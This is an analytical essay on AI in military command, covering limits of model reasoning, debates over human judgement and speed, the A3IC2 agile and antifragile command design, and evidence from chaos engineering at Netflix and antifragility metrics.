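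Hunter and Bowen rate undecidability as the highest hurdle. A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every possible case, and they cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such questions. This is weak evidence against AI commanders in particular, because the limit applies equally to any procedure a human staff might follow, and people play the game well without a method that covers every case.

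Hunter and Bowen were writing about "narrow" AI and, in a note, described general AI as science fiction. Models have since solved problems that had no known answer to copy. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations that had been open since the late 1970s. A finished proof is a chain of deductions, but finding one usually requires guessing why a statement might be true. These proofs are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that machine learning cannot go beyond its examples.

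Mathematicians, however, can check an answer before relying on it. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it had given a model about 4,000. A success rate of about one in eleven is excellent when failures use only computing time and a checker can find the successes. A headquarters that guessed the enemy's plan correctly one time in eleven would need a way to tell which guess was right before it acted.

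Models do less well on direct tests of abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (April 2026), a survey with its own benchmark, concluded that their abductive ability was still at an early stage. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and Nouri (2026), in *AbductionBench*, found that models given evidence bit by bit rarely revised their first hypothesis. When the models could choose what to investigate, their later steps were less relevant than their early ones. Such a model might decide from the first report that a convoy was resupplying a garrison, and keep that explanation even when later reports showed hospitals being emptied.

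These results show that models do abduction badly, but not that they are unable to do it. *Wiring the 'Why'* suggests using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to favour explanations that hold up under new evidence. People also cling to first impressions, though most earlier studies found them better than language models at abduction, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Its own experiment asked 120 people to choose between two explanations of events in short everyday stories, which is very different from seeing through an enemy's deception plan.

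### Johnson on orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, builds on Boyd's idea of orientation. Boyd thought that culture, inherited traits, past experience and unfolding events shape how commanders orient themselves, and that this orientation shapes what they notice, decide and do. Johnson argues that software without this context cannot replace commanders or even reliably assist them. This is a stronger claim than Goldfarb and Lindsay's, and stronger than some of Johnson's own examples support, since they include useful AI for logistics and for monitoring many data feeds at once.

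Johnson doubts that armed forces can keep machine prediction and human judgement apart, or limit the effects of AI to the tactical level. Johnson gives the example of a "digital triage assistant" that NATO and Johns Hopkins University were developing to help decide which casualties to treat first. If a bomb wounds both soldiers and civilians, any ranking of the patients contains a decision about whose lives take priority. A medic who follows the ranking under pressure may not realise that someone else has already made that decision.

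Johnson also borrows an argument from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents. In a complex system, the people nearest a fault need freedom to deal with it, because nobody at the top can foresee every failure. In a tightly coupled system, where each step quickly sets off the next, someone at the centre has to react at once. A system with both properties needs two incompatible kinds of management, and Johnson fears that AI will turn military command into such a system.

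The same tension affects people at both ends of the chain of command. Goldfarb and Lindsay want junior leaders who can read a political situation and also reprogram their tools. Johnson thinks this will probably be too much for them. If generals run squads from afar, as Simonetti and Tripodi also feared, junior officers will never get the practice they need for when an enemy jams the link.

### What better models change

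The arguments that have weakened most since 2023 are Hunter and Bowen's claim about reasoning and Johnson's remarks about machines that can handle only fixed, well-defined tasks. Johnson's conclusions always depended on AI being narrow. Johnson thought an artificial general intelligence (AGI), one that matches human abilities, could complete the whole OODA loop and outwit any human enemy. Other objections depend much less on how capable the model is.

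*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on why commercial success is a poor guide to war, revisits the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, such as those made by programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. AI can now write and repair code far faster than Parnas's colleagues could. But data on war remain scarce, and designers would still have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. A computer proof that the program meets its specification would not show that the specification describes the war correctly.

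Deception also remains a problem. A better model may detect today's decoys, but an enemy with a similar model can use it to design new ones. In WARBENCH, contradictory reports reduced the models' performance more than missing ones did, which suggests that planting false information may work better than jamming.

Better forecasts don't settle disputes over aims. Two allied governments can accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether to give up a province for a ceasefire. A model can set out the consequences of each choice, perhaps better than any adviser, but the governments disagree about which ones they are willing to accept. Johnson lists similar questions, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace.

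A government can dismiss a general and a court can try one, but neither can hold a model accountable in a comparable way. Johnson asks who would answer for a death that an algorithm helped to cause. That question is hard to answer, which is one reason to require human judgement over the use of force.

Scarce data and deception are reasons to expect a model to make mistakes, but a fair trial could in principle show that it makes fewer than a human staff does. Contested aims and accountability concern who has the right to decide, and a model does not gain that right by performing well in that trial.

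### War faster than human thought

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any force with humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. The prediction depends on AGI, which Lacey expects by 2035 even after doubling the timeline of the most pessimistic forecast.

Lacey cites the speed that forces have already gained as evidence. Lacey says that the Maven system made targeting five times as fast, that adding Anthropic's model Claude brought another tenfold increase, and that American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. If commanders had spent ten minutes on each strike, the work would have taken 57 hours a day, which several officers could share. Officers could not spend ten minutes on each decision in an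 exchange of drones and cyberattacks in which each side replied within seconds.

On this view, people would still matter, but they would do their work before the fighting, by setting the commander's intent. To do this, they would need to understand both AI and war as deeply as possible. The arrangement resembles mission command, with software in place of the subordinate. It also requires people to make the difficult judgements that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe before anyone knows what the war will look like.

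A government might order its software to keep a strait open without sinking civilian ships. Two hours later, the enemy might offer a ceasefire, and an ally might threaten to close its bases unless the government accepts. A capable model might guess what the government would now want, but the government may not know yet, and its ministers may need a night to agree. So even if Lacey is right about speed, a force needs some way to change the order or slow the fighting while its leaders decide. Lacey's argument applies best where the aim is simple and unlikely to change, as in shooting down missiles aimed at a city.

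### Judging the team instead of the model

If people and machines are to share the work, commanders need a way to judge whether the arrangement works. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that the usual test, the model's reliability, suits only some tasks. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Whether a shape is a tank is a puzzle, and someone can check the answer. What an enemy general will do next month is closer to a mystery. Even afterwards, the result may not show whether the advice was good, because the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

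Reliability can even be dangerous. Pfaff cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails than when it fails often.

Pfaff would ask instead how well the whole team of people, models and procedures fits its surroundings. In an invented example from Pfaff's longer monograph, *Fighting with Data*, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea, while it also searches past reports for similar cases.

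Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system shows people what matters clearly and without overwhelming them, as it did here by pointing out the odd spacing. Inferential fit is whether the team produces plausible explanations that suit the situation and help the team decide what to do. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team changes its mind when the evidence changes.

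Unlike Hunter and Bowen, Pfaff considers AI especially valuable for abduction. In the example, though, the soldiers suggest the explanations, while the model detects the anomaly and gathers evidence. This division of labour might make up for the models' tendency to stick with their first hypothesis, provided the soldiers abandon theirs more readily.

The approach is weaker against rare disasters. Pfaff compares trust in such a team to trust in one's senses, and adds that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. This reasoning is reasonable for a fight over a valley, where a wrong guess may lose a few vehicles, but it does not help with the fragility trap, in which one mistake can lose the war. Commanders also assess fit over repeated rounds of decisions, and they may not have completed any rounds in the opening hours of a war.

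### Shared models and shared blind spots

Teams on the same side can each fit their surroundings well and still all make the same mistake. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this danger "algorithmic monoculture". When many headquarters rely on similar AI, they lose the variety of thinking that helps someone notice a trick or a new kind of attack.

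Suppose three allied headquarters each have a 10 percent chance of missing a feint. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they use the same model in the same way. Using different models may remove only part of this risk. If half of each headquarters' misses come from a blind spot common to all the models, the chance that all three miss the feint is still about 5 percent, fifty times the independent figure.

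Different models may share blind spots, since all nine in WARBENCH did worse outside wars between states. Human staffs are a monoculture too, since officers attend the same colleges and read the same doctrine. One advantage of sharing a model is that engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once. But faults are harder to notice when every headquarters sees the same picture.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that officers will also lose what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the capacity to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that it develops through practice and fades when people habitually defer to machines. They want military academies to make officers explain their reasoning in writing, challenge one another's conclusions and keep the means to work without AI. Officers who practise this way will still make mistakes, but some will probably differ from the software's.

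## The design for agile, antifragile command

Officers who practise planning without AI are preparing for its failure. Simpson and colleagues would have the whole headquarters, including its software, practise coping with failures. Their design, A3IC2 (agile, antifragile, AI-enabled command and control), limits which decisions software may make, so that its worst mistakes stay small. A team or a program also causes failures on purpose, so that people and software can learn from them before an enemy causes worse ones.

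### Agile command

The word "agile" comes from David Alberts, a Pentagon research director. In *The Agility Advantage* (2011), he uses it to mean able to bring about changes in circumstances, cope with them or exploit them. Speed is only part of this, so a headquarters that gives up its spare radios and second supply route to get orders out faster may become less agile.

In *Agile Command & Control*, a paper for Australia's defence science organisation, Colmer describes agility as moving between ways of commanding. A force does this by changing who may decide, who talks to whom, and who receives which information. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, spotter planes had to fly back to their landing strips before anyone could analyse what they had seen. New orders took up to four hours, and by then the fire had moved. If the spotters had radioed the crews directly, and the crews had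 been free to act, all three would have changed at once. But when fires threaten two towns, somebody who can see both fires still has to divide the water bombers between them, and Colmer accepts that highly distributed command does not suit every situation.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, looks for three things as evidence that a force is agile: a change big enough to affect the outcome, performance that stays acceptable, and some capability that could account for that performance. Winning is not enough, since the enemy may have blundered. The capability can be passive or active, in the terms of *C2 Agility* (2017). A headquarters that survives a bombing because it has a thick roof shows passive agility, and one that moves out the night before shows active agility.

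### What antifragility adds

A headquarters that survives one bombing is not necessarily better prepared for the next. Taleb's word "antifragile" describes something that gains from shocks, as a muscle does from exercise. According to Simpson and colleagues, an antifragile headquarters differs in three ways from one that is only agile. It remembers what happened in past shocks, deliberately puts itself under stress, and "overcompensates", which means it improves by more than the last shock required. After a four-hour power cut, for example, it would buy batteries that last twelve hours.

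*Military Strategy in a Complex World* (Albino, Friedman and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of attacks that strengthened the enemy. Some insurgencies gain recruits from the attacks meant to crush them. The United States after Pearl Harbor and the Soviet Union after the German invasion of 1941 mobilised on a scale they would not otherwise have reached. In each case the attacker had assumed that attacking an enemy weakens it.

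### Convexity in numbers

Taleb defines fragility mathematically, by how a thing responds to variation. Compare two shocks of 0 and 10 with two steady shocks of 5. The average shock is the same, but its effect depends on the shape of the response:

| Response | Shock of 0 | Shock of 10 | Average of the two | Steady shock of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm equal to the square of the shock | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
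| Payoff equal to the shock minus 5, with losses capped at 1 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The system in the first row is fragile because variation doubles the harm. In the second row, variation raises the average payoff from 0 to 2. This kind of payoff curve is convex, meaning it bends upward.

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, write the comparison as a formula for any response *f*, average shock *x* and spread *λ*:

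F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

With *x* and *λ* both equal to 5, F is 25 units of extra harm in the first row and 2 units of extra payoff in the second. They apply the formula to cancer treatment, where a high dose followed by a low one can work better or worse than two equal doses. They also cite studies of patients on ventilators, in which constant high pressure harms the lungs but occasional spikes can reopen collapsed parts.

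The whole gain in the second row comes from the cap. Without it, the payoffs would be −5 and 5, which average zero, the same as the steady shock. A commander can create a cap by sending ten cheap drones to ten points on a riverbank. The force can lose no more than one drone at each point, and any of the drones might find an unguarded crossing.

Taleb and West say that, besides convexity over an ordinary range of shocks, an antifragile system needs a limit on its extreme losses, because it has to survive to gain. They add that a system is antifragile only to a certain kind of shock, and only within a certain range.

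The first row also shows why it helps to break up large shocks. Ten separate shocks of 1 do 10 units of harm in total, while one shock of 10 does 100. Simpson and colleagues rely on the same idea when they repeat Taleb's advice to prefer many small systems to one whose output has enormous consequences.

### The seven elements

A3IC2 has seven elements. The examples below imagine that an enemy missile has destroyed the main bridge on a supply route.

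| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Acting in time on a threat or an opportunity | Drivers have new routes within the hour |
| Flexibility | Having several ways to do a task | Ferries and helicopters can carry the cargo |
| Adaptability | Changing the organisation to suit the problem | The staff form a new team to run river traffic |
| Versatility | Performing acceptably on new tasks | The same team can run an evacuation |
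| Resilience | Recovering from a disruption | Deliveries are back to normal in a week |
| Innovativeness | Inventing new methods | Engineers make a bridge out of barges |
| Memory and feedback | Storing experience and using it | Next year's plan draws on records of what worked |

Six of the seven properties come from Alberts, and Simpson and colleagues add memory. They also extend flexibility to cover arrangements with small possible losses and large possible gains, and innovativeness to cover small experiments and overcompensation.

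They are inconsistent about which elements make the system antifragile. In one passage they count resilience and versatility, both of which Alberts already listed under agility. In another they name memory, the extended flexibility and the additions to innovativeness. The second list makes more sense, because a resilient headquarters can recover from a shock without learning anything from it.

### Deciding what to hand over

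Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to machines, which go to people, and when that division changes. Simpson and colleagues would base these decisions on how much harm a failure would do and how urgently the task needs a response.

Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues place tasks on a scale of risk in the slides for their talk, *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command And Control (A3IC2)*. Sense-making is at the low end, where engineers can build accurate models from real data. Tactical decisions are in the middle and need some synthetic data. Strategic decisions are at the high end, where training a model requires synthetic data and nobody knows how accurate the model is.

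Sense-making is safer partly because people add context before anyone acts. It also usually involves separate programs for video, photographs and documents, so if one misses a tank column, another may catch it. Simpson and colleagues admit that some of the risk has only shifted to these programs, because the decision now depends on what they found. They also doubt that human approval makes strategic advice safe, citing evidence that people who receive forecasts may take more risks. A commander shown a plan marked "99 percent" might do the same.

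In *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), Madison, McDowell and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, propose varying the partnership between people and AI with the complexity of the task, the time available and the certainty of the information. Certainty is a useful addition because an urgent task may look like a good one to automate even when all the reports come from a single radar.

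A fixed division of tasks between people and software would soon be out of date, so Simpson and colleagues want one that changes with events. Under what they call automated allocation logic, a task passes from a person to software, or back again, when certain conditions hold. They take this mechanism from *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (Abbass, 2019), an earlier paper by one of the group.

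### Defending against missiles and launching them

The same two tests, harm and urgency, explain why Simpson and colleagues might give software full control over defending against incoming hypersonic missiles but not over launching them. Such missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, so a few minutes could matter a great deal, though Simpson and colleagues give no timings.

A missile flying at five times the speed of sound, about 1.7 kilometres a second, arrives roughly 294 seconds after it is detected 500 kilometres away. Suppose a battery needs 90 seconds to confirm that the missile is real and 40 seconds for each attempt to shoot it down. The battery has time for two attempts if an officer takes two minutes to approve, and five if software approves at once. If each attempt independently has an even chance of success, the missile gets through 25 percent of the time with the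 officer and about 3 percent with the software.

A false alarm would usually waste a few interceptors, but it can also kill people, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Letting a real missile through may still be worse.

Suppose the same headquarters is considering a hypersonic strike on an enemy command post. The building will probably still be there in half an hour, so the staff have time to ask whether the post also controls the enemy's nuclear weapons, or whether diplomats are about to agree a ceasefire. Waiting would do little harm, and a mistake could widen the war.

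An adaptive system would handle interceptor launches and strikes on the enemy differently during one night. While things are quiet, an officer approves every interceptor launch. When ten fast-moving objects appear on radar, software takes control of the interceptors, and the officer regains control when the sky clears. The commander keeps the authority to approve strikes on the enemy throughout.

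The rule is less helpful when delay and error could both do great harm. For example, a mobile launcher may be ten minutes from firing at a city, but striking the launcher may start a larger war. Simpson and colleagues call for a "critical event" logic that weighs the need for speed against the consequences of failure, but they set no thresholds, so a government would have to choose them.

### Causing failures on purpose

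Chaos generation is the deliberate injection of extreme scenarios or failures into a command system. In A3IC2, a human "chaos team" would look for situations, including highly unlikely ones, in which the AI predicts badly. The developers would then find out why it failed, work out what it should have done, and retrain it to handle similar cases. A second AI could help search if its designers rewarded it for each scenario it found that made the first one fail.

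Simpson and colleagues also want to test the people and the network. They borrow from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a computer system to see how the rest responds. A chaos team might switch off a server, imitate a cyberattack or remove the officer who understands the fuel plan.

The results go into memory, along with those of real operations. A3IC2 keeps Brehmer's version of the OODA loop and adds a store of models that grows with every cycle. An air transport unit would record its priorities, the aircraft and routes it chose, and its cargo checks. Software that suggests courses of action would record the number and location of each side's units. The store would cover a headquarters' own forces much better than the enemy's, because the headquarters has far more data about them.

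### One cut data link, from start to finish

In a hypothetical exercise, a headquarters is planning the defence of a bridge when the chaos team cuts the link that carries drone reports to the planning software.

Sense-making fails first, and nobody notices right away. The screen still shows the enemy column 25 kilometres from the bridge, where the last report put it, but the column is moving at 15 kilometres an hour and by 10:40 is only 15 kilometres away. An officer notices the error only then, when a patrol radios that the column is at a village it should not have reached yet.

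When the link is lost, the function allocation changes. The software loses its authority to reassign aircraft, because that depends on current positions, but it still calculates fuel and driving times, which it can do from stored maps.

The commander's general idea, to hold the far bank and keep a reserve, does not depend on the link, but the detailed plan does. Officers mark up a paper map from radio reports and take three hours to produce two courses of action, where the software would have offered five in a few minutes. The commander chooses one and sends it by radio, and one battalion receives its orders late. The plan's exit criterion is to withdraw if more than 60 vehicles cross, but nobody can count them without the drones, so the commander substitutes a condition that soldiers on the bank can check.

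Afterwards the staff store the whole sequence, including the 40 minutes before anyone noticed the problem, the three hours of planning and the late order. An ordinary repair would add a warning for when the link fails. To overcompensate, engineers also retrain the software using old cases in which reports are removed or delayed, so that it shades a longer stretch of road as a report ages. The headquarters adds a second radio route and prepares for a day in which two links are down and a third carries false reports.

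A month later the chaos team cuts a different link without warning. If the staff notice in five minutes and have a plan in 90, they have probably gained something from the first failure. In *Beyond Resilience*, a paper on protecting power grids and other infrastructure, Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026) define this gain as the changed system's performance under a shock minus the original system's performance under the same shock. They want the change to help with a whole class of shocks, not only the one that prompted it.

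The comparison is hard to make because, as Flowerday and colleagues point out, there is usually only one system, so nobody can run the old and new versions side by side without a simulated copy. The staff may also have become more watchful because they expect another test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour and up-to-date evidence among the testing assumptions that AI agents undermine. If a supplier updated the model during the month, the improvement may have nothing to do with the exercise.

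### How well does the design hold up?

A3IC2 is a concept for which Simpson and colleagues built no system and reported no trial. The programme of the International C2 Institute's *26th ICCRTS*, where they presented the paper, lists it under emerging concepts and technologies. An army could still test most of the parts without building the whole. Cutting a link during an exercise and timing the response takes little equipment. For years, software companies have deliberately broken their own systems to test them.

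A more basic difficulty is that "antifragile" covers two different properties, a convex payoff and improvement over time. Suppose the headquarters whose harm is the square of the shock learns to halve the harm of every shock. The two uneven shocks now do 25 units of harm on average, and the steady one does 12.5. The headquarters has improved, but variation still doubles the harm, so it is as fragile as before in the shape of its payoff. The system with the capped payoff gains from variation every year but may never learn anything.

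Flowerday and colleagues therefore call a system antifragile only if it has both properties, which they measure separately. The best defence of A3IC2 is that it has a part for each. Function allocation limits losses, and chaos generation produces learning. But limiting losses only makes a headquarters sturdier. A convex payoff also requires large gains when events go its way, perhaps from keeping a reserve to send through an unexpected gap, and Simpson and colleagues say much less about such gains.

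Invented shocks are also limited by the imagination of whoever invents them, an objection Simpson and colleagues raise against synthetic training data. An AI that generates scenarios can try combinations no officer would think of, but only from the moves its simulator allows. Injecting effects instead of causes partly solves this. If a headquarters can work without its main data link, it can do so whether a flood, a jammer or a missile cut the link, and nobody has to predict which. This works well for things that break, but less well for deception, where the network runs perfectly and the picture is wrong. Outsiders such as allied officers would help there, because they don't share all of the staff's assumptions.

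*Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) goes further and argues that antifragility does not exist, because a system that benefits from particular shocks always stays vulnerable to others. In the 1980s, for example, large American investors protected themselves with a formula for selling shares as prices fell. By October 1987 more than a third of institutional investors were using it, and when the market dropped, their selling helped turn the fall into a crash. Headquarters could make the same mistake if each learns to switch to the same backup satellite, because they will overload it when they all need it.

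This criticism refutes the idea of a command system that gains from everything, but not a more modest claim, such as that a headquarters has become better at handling lost data links. Taleb and West already limit antifragility to a certain range of shocks. The same work observes that Taleb's antifragile examples tend to produce less than their fragile counterparts, as artisans produce less than factories. Similarly, a headquarters that spends a day each month disrupting its own network loses that day for other work.

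A command system must also survive an attack to benefit from it. Albino and colleagues note that any system is fragile if the attack is large enough and lasts long enough. The United States grew stronger after Pearl Harbor because most of its people and industry were out of reach and not yet mobilised, but the ships sunk there did not benefit. A theatre headquarters is more like those ships, and it cannot learn from a war that it loses in the first hour.

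Simpson and colleagues accept this condition and try to get round it through practice, since nobody dies when a chaos team cuts a link. Albino and colleagues likewise advise forces to "fail early, often, and small". But small failures may not prepare a force well for large ones. A staff that has coped with a missing link for an afternoon has not shown that it could cope for six weeks with half its officers dead. A headquarters can also improve every month and still fall behind an enemy that learns faster.

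Finally, somebody has to control a system that reallocates its own tasks. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) raises this as a general problem with dynamic allocation, because it has to be clear whether the person or the machine holds authority and responsibility. In the missile example, an enemy who knows that ten fast objects will trigger a handover to software can send ten decoys and so choose when the officers step back.

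Simpson and colleagues make the division of work between people and AI part of the command concept, so the commander's intent and the nation's aims determine the rules in advance. Alternatively, a person can decide every change. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) calls a system "adaptable" when the AI suggests a new division of work and a person accepts or rejects it. People tend to prefer this arrangement, but it gives them one more decision to make, probably when they are busiest.

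A mixture seems better than either. Software could give up a task on its own at any time, as it did when the link failed, but would need a person's consent to take one on. The exception would be a few narrow defensive tasks, each with a time limit, that the commander had approved beforehand. Decoys could still make the software waste interceptors, but not attack anyone.

The commander also needs to know that the software has understood the rules. Madison and colleagues describe two briefings that the US Army uses to check this with people. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. A language model could give both briefings. Mistakes in its restatement would expose misunderstandings before they did any harm, although it could still act wrongly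 after restating everything correctly.

### Decentralised command

Armed forces can also make command sturdier by depending less on headquarters. *Surfing the Chaos* (Bryant, 2018) begins with the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Admiral Nelson divided his smaller fleet into two columns and sailed them straight at the enemy line, which made it almost impossible for either side to control the battle. Nelson was killed, but his captains were used to acting on their own and still won.

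Bryant, a US Air Force colonel who worked on cyber defence, expects both sides in a future war to break into each other's networks. Bryant asks what would happen if 10 percent of orders were false. A unit that received ten orders a day would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one false order, and would soon distrust the rest. Bryant proposes a form of mission command, in which field commanders coordinate among themselves while the theatre commander sends broad guidance and reinforcements.

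This has an advantage over A3IC2 because nobody has to foresee the shock. If a headquarters stops communicating for any reason, the units already know what it wanted. It also lets units use different methods. Albino and colleagues argue that a force learns faster when its units do this and copy what works, which is difficult for an army that standardises everything. The weaker methods still fail, and some units are harmed as a result.

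Units that act on their own can also interfere with one another. Madison and colleagues write that at Nasiriyah in 2003, a fast advance disrupted communications between Marine units and aircraft, and an American A-10 attacked Marines by mistake. Some theatre decisions cannot be delegated. If three generals want the only reserve division, somebody above them has to choose. The Australian concept that Colmer describes is meant to allow both independent action and central decisions, with a fixed hierarchy of command and flexible control of who works for whom.

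Decentralising command to software is a further step, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether every principle of mission command can apply to machines. A program that has lost contact with headquarters might not recognise, as a captain could, that the original aim no longer makes sense.

Bryant and the designers of A3IC2 agree that forces need practice. Bryant wants exercises in which friendly forces routinely lose, and in which referees grade them on how well they carried out the commander's intent after things went wrong. Training with broken equipment leaves less time to learn to use it when it works. Fighter pilots, for example, can fix their position from landmarks but rarely practise it because GPS is so much easier.

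### Keeping people who can work without machines

Losing the link in the exercise would have been much worse if no one had known how to plan on a paper map. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI should shrink the part of a staff that gathers data and prepares briefings, and largely spare the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it. Headquarters would become smaller, but a larger share of their officers would have the experience to challenge the software's output. The article proposes trying this in one headquarters before the Pentagon changes the rest.

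CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* puts more emphasis on cutting staff. It traces the American staff system to Napoleon's time and describes it as too slow for a war in which AI agents act in milliseconds. Large central staffs are also good targets, since China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes.

The number of planners to keep at a headquarters depends partly on whether a network failure or an enemy strike is more likely. Spare planners are invaluable if the network fails, but they add to the casualties if the enemy finds the headquarters. Suppose each experienced planner has a 20 percent chance of being unavailable in a crisis. A headquarters with one planner would have nobody available 20 percent of the time, while one with three would have nobody less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation assumes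 that planners are lost independently, but a single missile can kill three people in the same tent. Three planners at separate sites, able to talk by radio, are therefore much safer than three at one site.

Having many planners does not help if they have lost their skills by leaving the work to software. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) credits this paradox of automation to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The officer who took over at 10:40 had to do in three hours, under pressure, what the software normally did in minutes. An officer who had never done it before might not have finished by nightfall. Staff exercises are a fairly inexpensive way to prevent this because, as Madison and colleagues explain, a commander can train the staff without deploying the whole unit. A headquarters that runs 20 exercises a year could switch the AI off without warning in four or five.

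## Engineering tests of systems that gain from shocks

A headquarters that switched off its own AI several times a year would be borrowing from chaos engineering, which software companies have practised for more than a decade. A3IC2 needs past shocks to make it better at handling new ones, and these companies' experience is a good place to look for evidence that this can happen. None of the systems below has clearly shown it, though some have recovered well from real failures and some have become better at handling failures they had practised.

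### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Netflix runs most of its service on servers rented from Amazon, any of which can fail. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. They later added Chaos Gorilla, which disables a group of data centres, and Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise that simulates the loss of a region.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, which at Netflix is the number of viewers who start a video each second. They predict that this measure will stay the same in two groups of users, cause a fault for only one group, and look for a difference between them.

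In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe a platform they built to test how a video streaming system copes when parts of it fail. One example is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to start the film from the beginning. To test this, the platform would pick 1 percent of users at random to experience the fault and another 1 percent as a control group. It stops the experiment early if too many viewers are affected, and never lets experiments touch more than 5 percent of a region's traffic. A headquarters can't do this in a real campaign, because it can't set aside a small part of a battle for experiments.

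Tests on the platform revealed real weaknesses. In one experiment, engineers delayed a request by about 900 milliseconds. The program making the request was set to wait so long for replies that all its workers were soon tied up, and it began rejecting new work. The engineers fixed this by shortening the maximum wait.

Each experiment compares users exposed to a fault with users who are not, over the same period, so it measures how well the system copes at that time. To show that the system had improved, Netflix would have to repeat the experiment after the repair and compare the two results. Netflix does repeat experiments, but mainly because its engineers change the software hundreds of times a day, which soon makes old results unreliable.

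In a 2013 article in ACM Queue, Ariel Tseitlin, then a director at Netflix, made the stronger claim that the system gets better the more times and ways it fails. He supported this by describing company practices, such as having developers repair their own services and discuss mistakes without blame. These practices could well improve the system, but he described them without measuring their effect.

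Better evidence comes from a shock Netflix did not plan. In September 2014 Amazon restarted about a tenth of its servers to fix a security flaw. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that this affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database machines, and 22 of them failed to restart. Netflix's software replaced all 22 with little human help, and the service stayed online. Engineers had written the replacement tools after they began using Chaos Monkey on the database a year earlier, so that practice had helped prepare Netflix for the restart.

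The pattern of failure was also partly new, because Netflix had practised losing a third of its machines at once but not a tenth of them one by one over several days. Each failure was still of a familiar kind, and Netflix kept three copies of all its data, which would have helped even without practice.

A year later, several large companies lost hours of operation in an Amazon outage, while Netflix lost only a few minutes, according to Cameron (2018) in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*. The comparison is limited because those companies may have differed from Netflix in many other ways, such as how much they spent on backups.

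Success stories are probably over-represented too. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 pieces by practitioners on chaos engineering, and 32 of them came from the websites of companies that sell tools.

Flowerday and colleagues separate chaos engineering, a method, from antifragility, a property that the method may or may not produce. They analysed 14 attacks on an industrial control test rig and found that later attacks tended to disturb it less than earlier ones. This doesn't establish that the rig benefited from the earlier attacks. The records don't show anyone adapting it between attacks or what type each attack was, so the later attacks may have been milder.

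### Scoring improvement with RESMETRIC

*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a tool that measures improvement. The tool takes a graph of a system's performance over time, finds each dip, and scores how well the system handled it. The scores include the lowest level that performance reached and the recovery rate, which is 1 divided by the length of the dip. The tool then checks whether the scores rise from one disruption to the next.

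The paper defines the resulting antifragility score, α, in words instead of an equation. If every score is lower than the one before, α is 0. If the scores keep rising, α is 1 plus the average improvement. In mixed cases it lies between 0 and 1 and reflects "the ratio of upward to downward changes". Here is how four invented headquarters would do, taking the improvement as the average change per disruption:

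| Headquarters | Lowest performance in three disruptions | Changes | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | +0.10, +0.10 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 | +0.15, −0.05 | 0.75 or 0.50 |
| C | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | −0.10, −0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | +0.01, +0.01 | 1.01 |

B has two possible scores because the definition is ambiguous. Read literally, the definition gives a ratio of 0.15 to 0.05, or 3, which is outside the permitted range. Koenig and colleagues presumably mean upward change as a share of all change, which is 0.75 by size and 0.50 by number of changes.

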